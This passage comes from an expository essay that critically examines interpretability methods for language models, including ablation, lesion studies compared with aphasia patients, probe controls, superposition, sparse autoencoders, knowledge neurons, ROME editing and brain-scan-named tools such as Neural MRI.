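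The split has to separate whole stimuli. If the tokens of one story, or two versions of it, are divided between the halves, the halves will agree because they share material. No split can reveal a flaw that affects the whole stimulus set. For example, if the tokenizer breaks up the non-words in both halves, neurons that respond to fragments will be selected consistently. Only a different contrast can expose them, such as sentences against the same words in scrambled order.

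### What zero does to a network

Even a stable set of units can give misleading results under ablation. The value zero has no special status in a hidden state. If a neuron averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is 16 standard deviations from its normal value, and later layers receive an input unlike any they met in training. The average squared change from replacing an activation with zero or with its mean $\mu$ is

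$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-0)^2\big]=\mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\mu)^2\big]=\sigma^2.$$

For this neuron, the two values are 64.25 and 0.25. Zeroing the neuron removes both the information it carries about the text and a constant that the rest of the network relies on.

Normalization spreads the damage to other neurons. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate with the value 60 and 4,095 others with a typical size of 0.5. The vector's length is about 68, or about 32 without the large coordinate. A model that divides by the length before the next layer will therefore make the other 4,095 coordinates about 2.1 times as large as usual, even though the experiment was meant to remove only one neuron.

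Mean replacement avoids most of this by substituting the neuron's average over ordinary text, which removes the variation but keeps the constant part. However, the averages of several neurons may form a combination that never occurs. If two neurons take only the values (1, −1) and (−1, 1), equally often, their averages are (0, 0), which matches neither state.

Activation patching uses values from a real run instead. For theory of mind, one could write two stories of equal length. In the first, Anna leaves the room before her brother moves the ball from the basket to the box. In the second, she stays and watches. The researcher copies the selected units' activations from the second story into the model as it processes the first. If those units carry information about what Anna saw, the model should now answer that she will look in the box. It should still answer correctly when asked where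 the ball was at the start. Random damage is unlikely to produce this change, so success would be much stronger evidence of what the units do than a lower benchmark score. However, the copied activations may conflict with the rest of the run.

None of these replacements solves the problem of redundancy. If two groups of neurons can each do the same job, removing one does no visible harm, as with the six neurons that predict a vowel after "an". Whole layers can also be redundant. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models kept their scores on MMLU exam questions after losing 40% of their layers, although their prediction of ordinary text got steadily worse. A model with fixed weights can't reorganize over months as a brain can after a stroke, but its remaining parts can still supply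 what is missing within a single forward pass. An ablation that does no visible harm is therefore poor evidence that a unit plays no part in a task. Removing groups together, or keeping a group while removing everything around it, gives better evidence.

### Double dissociation

Damage to something general can look like damage to a specific skill. Suppose arithmetic and questions about beliefs both depend on one signal with a strength of 6. Arithmetic needs a strength of at least 2, and belief questions need at least 5. If damage reduces the signal to 4, the model fails the belief questions but does arithmetic as well as before. Someone who tested only this amount of damage might conclude that it had hit a theory-of-mind network.

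The classic remedy in neuropsychology is a double dissociation. One patient loses skill A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A. A single shared signal can't produce both cases, because any damage that weakens it enough to abolish the easier task will abolish the harder one too. For a language model, let $\Delta_{\text{task},\,\text{units}}$ be the drop in a task's score after removing a set of units. With $M$ for the units from the mathematics localizer and $B$ for those from the belief localizer, the test requires both

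$$\Delta_{\text{math},M}>\Delta_{\text{math},B}\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta_{\text{belief},B}>\Delta_{\text{belief},M}.$$

Each comparison is within one task, which matters because a ten-point drop may be much more serious on one benchmark than on another.

Jamaa and colleagues ran the second comparison on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. It failed on all three, because removing the mathematics units did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind units. The mathematics units were useful for reading stories about people, and many tasks may need them.

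*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating key neurons for verbs in Llama 3 changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2% and 4.1%. These large effects show that the neurons matter for producing the right kind of word. Before calling them verb neurons and adjective neurons, one would also want to know how often ablating the verb set disrupts adjectives, and vice versa.

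A double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate modules. Both tasks may use one large network but rely more heavily on different parts of it, so damage to those parts can produce opposite patterns. Testing thousands of lesions will also turn up some pairs that dissociate by chance, so the pattern has to appear again on new questions with the units fixed in advance.

### Comparing damaged models with stroke survivors

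Fridriksson and colleagues at the University of South Carolina study aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. They damaged a model one layer at a time, rather than selecting units with a localizer, gave it the tests that their patients take, and compared the errors. They released the study as a preprint in February 2026, and the journal *Patterns* published it in November.

The model was LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, which can name pictures, and the damage was confined to its language part. For a chosen share of a layer, the researchers multiplied each weight by random noise:

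$$w' = w\,(1+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

They varied the layer from 1 to 40, the share from 10% to 90%, and $\sigma$ from 0 to 1.9 in steps of 0.1. This gives 40 × 9 × 20 = 7,200 versions, of which the 360 with $\sigma = 0$ are undamaged. At $\sigma = 1.9$, about 30% of the affected weights change sign.

One test was picture naming and the other was completing sentences and answering simple questions. Software sorted the wrong answers into six types:

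| Error | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A word related in meaning | "goat" for *sheep* |
| Phonemic | A word or non-word that sounds similar | "sheeb" for *sheep* |
| Mixed | Related in both meaning and sound | "rat" for *cat* |
| Unrelated | A real word with no clear relation | |
| Neologism | A non-word with little resemblance to the target | |
| No response | Silence, or "I don't know" | |

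Light damage changed little. When 30–50% of a layer was damaged, semantic and unrelated errors dominated. At 60–90%, the model increasingly gave no answer. Semantic errors were most common with damage to layers 8 to 20, while damage to the first five layers had little effect.

The patient database covers 410 people with long-term aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke. The analysis used the 214 with suitable naming data and the 184 with suitable sentence data. For each of 24 brain regions, Fridriksson and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the amount of damage from a patient's mix of errors, then tested it on patients left out of the fitting. The highest $R^2$ was 0.26 for naming, in a bundle of fibres called the superior longitudinal fasciculus, and 0.21 for sentences. Even in the best region, a patient's errors explained only about a quarter of the variation in damage,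 though the researchers call this accuracy moderate to high.

They then fed the damaged models' errors into the same regressions to predict a brain lesion for each model. To check each prediction, they found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's and correlated the predicted lesion with those patients' average lesion. They did the same with five patients chosen at random as a baseline. The matched patients gave the higher correlation for 67.1% of 1,987 damaged models in naming and 68.3% of 2,228 in sentence completion, where chance would be 50%. The gains in correlation were small, with a median of 0.073 for naming and 0.081 for sentence completion, and a mean of 0.013 for naming.

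Fridriksson and colleagues argue that the method does not guarantee this agreement, but the method does make it likely. The final regressions were fitted to all the patients, including the five who serve as the check. A regression will tend to match any mix of errors within the human range to the kind of lesion found in patients with similar errors. An invented mix in that range should therefore also beat the random baseline, even without a language model. Running a few thousand invented mixes through the procedure would show how much of the 67% is due to the model.

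The researchers see this difficulty in another finding. The regressions predicted damage along the lower, "ventral" language pathway for models with mostly semantic errors, and along the upper, "dorsal" pathway for models with mostly phonemic errors. Patients show the same pattern, and the researchers caution that the regressions may have learned it from the patient data used to train them.

They also note that the study was limited to one model, two tasks, and English-speaking patients from one centre. Phonemic errors were much rarer in the model than in patients, which they attribute to tokens, since a model that assembles words from large pieces has few chances to get a single sound wrong. Similar errors can also have different causes. A patient may be silent because they can't find a word, while a heavily damaged model may have stopped producing usable output. According to Europa Press'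 *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, Fridriksson stressed that the correspondence is between patterns of failure, not between structures.

ALLT.AI, where Fridriksson is chief executive, was less careful. It announced in the press release *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026) that "the AI failed like a human brain". The paper discloses that he and a co-author have ownership interests in companies with patents on the method. Independent replication would be valuable, though these interests are no reason to dismiss the data.

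Other studies differ on how closely damage to a model reproduces aphasia. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that particular kinds of damage can reproduce the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors, though errors that replace a word with a similar-sounding real word are again much too rare. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) found that damaging components linked to a subtype of aphasia produced more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random damage of the same size. In *What happens when you damage a language model's brain*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five models of about a billion weights each and found every type of aphasic symptom, but in markedly different proportions than in patients.

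With thousands of damaged models and only a handful of error types, some model will closely match almost any patient. In the South Carolina study, 88 patients had exactly the same counts of each response type as some damaged model on the ten sentence items, but the counts don't show which items went wrong. A stricter test would fit the damage to a patient's answers on half the items and predict the errors on the other half.

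## Where learned knowledge is stored: regions, directions or weights

Damage experiments can show that a model needs certain units, but users of a brain-scan tool often want to know what the model has learned and where that knowledge is stored. Costa and colleagues present their region maps as a step towards finding out. When true and fake articles separate on a map, a viewer might conclude that the label is readable from the activations, that the model uses it, and that the coloured areas store the knowledge behind it. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true without the next.

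Suppose a decoder is given the text "My blue notebook says that the capital of Veldania is Morrow. The capital of Veldania is" and continues with "Morrow". The country and the city are invented. A probe trained on many versions of this text could probably read the colour of the notebook from the hidden states. But if changing "blue" to "red" doesn't affect the answer, the decoder isn't using the colour to produce it.

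The name "Morrow" can be read from the activations, and the model uses it, since it would answer differently if a researcher patched in activations from a text with another city. But the name isn't stored in the weights, because Veldania never appeared in the training data. The weights can only supply a general ability to copy a name from earlier in the text.

The prompt "The capital of Canada is" doesn't contain the answer, so "Ottawa" has to come from the model's weights. The weights still contain it while the model reads a soup recipe, even though the activations may then have nothing to do with Canada. A scan of activations can therefore miss stored information, and it can also show information from the prompt that the weights don't store.

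### What a probe's score means

Showing that information can be read from hidden states is harder than it looks, because the probe that reads it is itself a trained model. If the hidden states identify each word, a large enough probe can memorize a list of words and their labels, and its high score is then weak evidence about the language model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. One of their tasks was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always be a verb, for example. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

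$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units predicts meaningless labels almost as well. The control task can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes the word easier to recognize.

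*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but always has the same label in the control task, so the linguistic and control tasks differ in more than their connection to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether activations are no help in predicting random labels. Its own probe scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which accounts for the probe's effort as well as its accuracy.

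The disagreement is partly about which question a probe should answer. The most powerful probe gives the best estimate of whether information is present at all, as argued in the first of these critiques. But showing that information is present establishes little, because the hidden states of all tokens together preserve much of the text. A simple probe is better for measuring how accessible the information is, and Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for that purpose in their 2026 survey.

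LLM-MRI's probe predicts labels for whole documents, so the control needs some adapting. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that control tasks suit words but are less clearly applicable to sentences. If every news article got its own random label, a probe could memorize the training articles but would still be right only half the time on new ones, so the control would always look reassuring. Giving each newspaper a random label would be more useful. A probe that predicts these labels for new articles must be recognizing the newspaper, and it could use the same information to tell true articles from fake.

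*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

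### From readable to used

Even with a good control, a probe shows only what can be read from the model's activations. Belinkov calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the two separately and the model never depends on the probe.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this by training models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied. Learning the property couldn't help a model with its task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

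Other researchers altered the hidden states and watched the output. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe uses, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from a hidden state $h$ by computing

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

Elazar and colleagues repeatedly removed the information a probe used to read a property, training a new probe after each removal until the property was hard to read. Belinkov recounts that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily make the model's word predictions much worse. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, adjusted the hidden states of an earlier recurrent model in line with a probe for singular and plural, and the model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Models therefore use only some of the information that probes can read, and researchers can't tell which from the probe's score.

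### Three concepts in two neurons

The formula above removes a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A model can use directions to represent more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts. Sport adds (1, 0) to the activations, politics adds (−0.5, 0.87), and health adds (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adds the results.

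| Article about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sport score | Politics score | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Politics | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Health | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Sport and politics | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer sets negative scores to zero, it perfectly identifies the topic of any article that has only one. For the article on both sport and politics, it finds the right topics at half strength. When all three topics are present, they cancel out and the article appears to be about none of them, so the code works only if few concepts are active at once.

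*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn such codes in training. Each network had to compress a list of concepts $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When concepts often occurred together, a network with two neurons gave each of the two most important concepts its own dimension and ignored the rest. When concepts were rarer, it fitted in four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the assumptions behind the model, which are that concepts are rare, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance.

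*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the case where all concepts are equally important. If a network represents no more concepts than it has neurons, their directions can be at right angles. Beyond that number, the directions have to overlap, and the network may represent all the concepts or leave some out.

Real hidden states have far more than two neurons. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. If 20 other concepts are each active at a strength of 1, they disturb a concept's score by about $0.036\sqrt{20}$, or 0.16. With 500 active concepts, the disturbance would be about 0.81, nearly as large as the signal.

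### What grouping hides

Methods that group neurons would miss the three topics in the example. In a corpus with equal numbers of articles on sport, politics and health, the two neurons are uncorrelated, so a correlation graph has no edge between them, even though politics and health each involve both neurons. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot single one out. Standard ICA returns no more sources than there are neurons, so it could find at most two concepts.

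Grouping documents doesn't work either. Articles on politics alone are at (−0.5, 0.87), those on politics and sport at (0.5, 0.87), and those on politics and health at (−1, 0). All three positions include the same politics vector, but a map would show them in separate places, and a user might conclude that the model has no consistent representation of politics. LLM-MRI puts each document in a single cell, so its regions tend to reflect combinations of concepts. Ten concepts that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, far more than the 100 cells in a ten-by-ten grid.

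A linear probe could find politics in the example if someone supplied the labels. Without labels, researchers need another way to find the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer list of features $f$ and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f.$$

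A common version of the training reduces

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a proposed direction. With three features and enough single-topic articles, the autoencoder should recover sport, politics and health. For a real model, nobody knows the right number of features, so the user has to choose it. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

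In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still using sparse autoencoders, but their advantage over simpler methods was in doubt. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses them to measure how much superposition a network has, and Anthropic's attribution graphs depend on transcoders, a closely related type of network. However, the dead-salmon problem applies to the features sparse autoencoders learn too, since untrained transformers also yield plausible ones. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the model's own feed-forward units are almost as easy to interpret as the learned features. If so, researchers may be able to get much of that interpretability without training a second network.

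### An informal search for concept regions

jskim, in *I ran an fMRI on LLMs*, compared regions and directions in the same models. It is one person's post on the developer site DEV Community, and nobody has reviewed it. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Linear probes had to assign inputs to one of ten categories, so guessing would score 0.10. They scored 0.80 on Qwen and 0.97 on Gemma-2.

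jskim also picked the most selective neurons separately on two random halves of the stimuli. The two sets shared between 0% and 5% of their members. Switching off the 20 most selective neurons made almost no difference to how well the category could be identified further on, and neither did switching off 20 random ones. Removing one direction did great damage, lowering a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing by as much as 0.52 on average.

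jskim concludes from this that a concept is a direction and not a region. The low overlap fits a widely spread code. The post reports that a direction involves about 2,000 of 3,584 neurons. If all 2,000 were about equally selective, the top 20 would be random, and the top-20 lists from two halves of the stimuli would share only about 1% of their neurons.

The ablation comparison is uneven because one operation changes 20 neurons and the other changes thousands. A better control would remove random directions, or as many selective neurons as the concept's direction uses. The post also doesn't give the exact method for measuring the effect. If the measurement came from a probe on a later layer, the experiment shows that the model doesn't rebuild the category after the direction is removed, but not that its answers depend on the category. To jskim's credit, the post includes disappointing results.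 Concepts at first seemed 60 times more localized in the features of a sparse autoencoder than in neurons, but only 2.4 times with a better autoencoder.

### Evidence for localized units

Peer-reviewed work has found single neurons with a clear role. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, studied how BERT chooses between singular determiners ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those"). For each of 283 determiner-noun pairs, they used 1,000 sentence contexts to search for the neurons that contributed most to the choice. The search identified one feed-forward neuron for every plural pair. It identified another for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". It did not identify either neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number.

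Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". But it also extended to "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues therefore think that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Editing the neurons also had a limited effect, reversing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

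These findings are compatible with jskim's, because the two studies examined different parts of the models. jskim's neurons appear to belong to the hidden state, which has 3,584 coordinates in two of the three models. The additions in the residual stream treat all coordinates alike. Leaving normalization aside, rotating all the hidden states and adjusting the weight matrices to match would change the hidden-state neurons but leave the model's outputs exactly the same. That isn't possible inside a feed-forward layer, where the function $g$ acts on each number separately, so a concept has more reason to line up with a single neuron there. The six neurons that predict a vowel after "an" are also feed-forward neurons.

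### Feed-forward layers as memories

A neuron with a clear role is still part of the activity, and activity isn't storage. Research on storage has concentrated on the weights of the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the feed-forward formula as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

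The key $k_i$ is a column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the value $v_i$ is a row of $W_{\text{out}}$. The better the token's vector matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. On this view, each neuron is a memory entry whose key matches a pattern in the text and whose value makes certain next words more likely.

To find out what activates the keys, Geva and colleagues took 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 beginnings of sentences that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as the same last word. In the later layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as a key in layer 16 that responded to text about television shows.

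The values were harder to interpret. In the first ten layers, the next word a value ranked highest almost never matched the word that followed the key's top example. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Annotating the keys of an untrained model would also help, because even a random key has some inputs that match it best, and these may share a word.

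A layer combines its entries instead of looking one up, which is a more basic problem with picturing it as a memory with separate entries. A typical input activates 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries, or roughly 400 to 2,000 at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and linked individual facts to individual neurons. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is", in several wordings. Each feed-forward neuron got a score for its contribution to the right answer:

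$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer. They kept neurons with high scores in most wordings of the same fact, to exclude those that respond to a particular phrase.

The search covered 27,738 facts and found 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five, so that number is a result of their method, not a finding about BERT. The low overlap between facts is more informative, since two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

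Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. A 29% fall would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still leave the right answer on top. The suppression test also comes close to repeating the criterion that selected the neurons. As written, the selection formula changes only one neuron, so its integral equals $P(\bar w_i)-P(0)$, the drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero.

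Dai and colleagues got better evidence from new sentences they collected from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a sentence contained both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the second one masked, and 0.019 when the sentence was chosen only for containing the first part. They also tried to replace facts by changing the value vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, and never when they changed random neurons.

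### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned to decoders and looked for layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the software saves all hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
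3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software puts back one hidden state from the clean run.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much of the missing information that hidden state carries. Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL and found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only feed-forward outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered at most 1.6.

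They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when they process the end of its name. To test this, they changed the weights with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the matrix $W$ at the exit of a feed-forward layer as a store that returns the value $Wk$ for the key $k$. Let $k_*$ be the key for the Space Needle and $v_*$ a value that makes the model answer "Paris". In the simplest case, where $k_*$ has length 1 and all directions are equally common among the keys, the new matrix is

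$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top.$$

The edited matrix returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $(k_*\cdot k)$ times the change for $k_*$. A subject whose key is at right angles to $k_*$ isn't affected, and one whose key has a dot product of 0.3 with $k_*$ gets 30% of the change. The full formula corrects for how common different keys are in Wikipedia text.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set of false statements they compiled for the purpose. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 edits.

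| Method | New answer beats the old | Same in other wordings | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning changed the fact but also spoiled many similar ones, and editing knowledge neurons barely worked. ROME did well on all three measures. Edits to the middle layers also generalized best, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

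### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work better in layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by editing each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in different layers.

The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, their correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing them in layer 6 still worked. The averages that Meng and colleagues compared did not show this.

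ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task copied its set-up, with noise on the subject's name.

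A possible explanation is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 4 to 8 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", making 5 in total. An edit that makes layer 12 add 8 for "Paris" will change the answer, although layer 12 never contained the fact. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. jskim's informal experiments also support this explanation, since adding a direction in several consecutive layers had the same effect as adding a correspondingly larger amount in one.

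A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong, but they think it shows something different, namely where the activations carry a fact during a forward pass. They caution that their results come from short English prompts and two models, and may not hold for larger models.

### Is the edited content knowledge?

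Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights store "token expression patterns" and that calling these patterns knowledge is, at best, an oversimplification. After a ROME edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still called Rome the capital of Italy when the sentence began with the city. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

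The examples show that ROME changes less than a whole fact, but they are weaker evidence about what the model stored before the edit. Meng and colleagues had already reported that the model stores the two directions of a statement separately, so changing both takes two edits. A model could know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada through several associations, and editing one would leave the others intact.

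Later work keeps the idea of knowledge neurons but looks for stricter ways to choose them. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text. It reports that its neurons gave the best combination of suppressing the target knowledge and sparing the rest. An earlier method spared the rest better but had less effect on the target. These results measure how specific the damage is, but they don't establish where the knowledge is stored, because interrupting any necessary step in recalling a fact would also suppress it.

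The invented capital described earlier would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on "The capital of Veldania is Morrow" in many wordings, keep a copy of the old weights, and then restore those weights one layer at a time. If restoring one layer removed the fact and restoring any other layer left it intact, that would be strong evidence that the model stored the fact in that one layer. If the fact survived every single-layer restoration, they could restore groups of layers to see whether several held copies. Facts from the original training may be spread differently, since they appeared among billions of other sentences.

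## How far the comparison with brain imaging holds

LLM-MRI is named after one kind of brain scan. Neural MRI, a more ambitious tool, has five modes, each named after a different kind. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) presents it as the first working instrument of a future medicine for AI models, which would have its own diagnoses and treatments. According to Jeong, each mode shows about a model what the medical scan of the same name shows about brain tissue. Each mode computes something specific, so we can check this claim one mode at a time.

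### Five scans

| Mode | What the medical scan shows | What Neural MRI computes |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy, through the contrast between tissues | The number of layers, attention heads and weights |
| T2 | Fluid and swelling | The mean, variance, kurtosis and norm of the weights in each part of a layer |
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen during a task | Activations on a chosen prompt |
| DTI | The diffusion of water along nerve fibres | The effect on the output of corrupting activations |
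| FLAIR | Lesions that the signal from brain fluid would otherwise hide | Unusual attention patterns, activations and confidence levels |

A medical T1 scan shows the brain of one particular person, including a tumour if there is one. Neural MRI's T1 mode reads a model's specifications, so it gives the same result for every model with the same architecture, even one with random weights. Its numbers also need checking, since it reports 3.205 billion weights for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while the page of *Neural MRI Scanner* lists 2.6 billion. The difference is close to the size of Gemma's table of word vectors, which has 256,000 × 2,304, or about 590 million, weights. Gemma uses that table both to read tokens and to predict them, so the scan probably counted it twice.

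The T2 mode does examine the individual model, since training sets the weights. But if someone shuffled all the numbers within each weight matrix, the mean, variance, kurtosis and usual norm would stay the same, and the model would produce gibberish. The mode can detect a layer whose weights are all nearly zero, but a normal result is very weak evidence that the model works properly. Doctors also know from many patients what a bright patch on a T2 scan tends to mean, while nobody has comparable experience with the kurtosis of weights.

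The fMRI mode comes closest to its namesake because both record activity during a task. But brain researchers usually interpret the difference between two conditions, while a map of one prompt only shows which activations are large. It is better to use Neural MRI to compare several prompts, which it can display side by side.

The DTI mode is probably the most informative of the five and one of the least like the scan it is named after. Diffusion tensor imaging follows bundles of nerve fibres that exist whatever the person is doing, and it can't show which direction signals travel. Neural MRI's version replaces activations with corrupted ones and measures how the output changes, as causal tracing does. This is an intervention, closer to a lesion experiment than to a scan, and its results depend on the prompt.

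Neural MRI's FLAIR mode shares little more than its name with the medical method. Medical FLAIR suppresses one known signal to make others visible, whereas the tool combines several warning signs and suppresses none. One of these signs is high similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers, though some similarity is normal in a residual stream. The tool's page says this mode detects bias and hallucination, but none of the signals that Jeong lists measures either. A model can be confident and wrong, and its confidence can fall simply because a sentence could continue in many ways.

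### Four cases

Jeong supports the tool with four cases, which use Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The standard prompt is "The capital of France is".

The first case treats Gemma as a healthy baseline. Its activations changed smoothly from layer to layer, and only 9% of its components lay on a critical path. The automatic report rated the architecture and activations normal, issued a warning about the large table of word vectors, and called the other two scans notable. Jeong had no established range of healthy values, so whichever model came first would have defined what was normal. Calling this a scan of factual recall is also questionable, because according to the fourth case, Gemma's most likely next word was "a" (20.7%), not "Paris".

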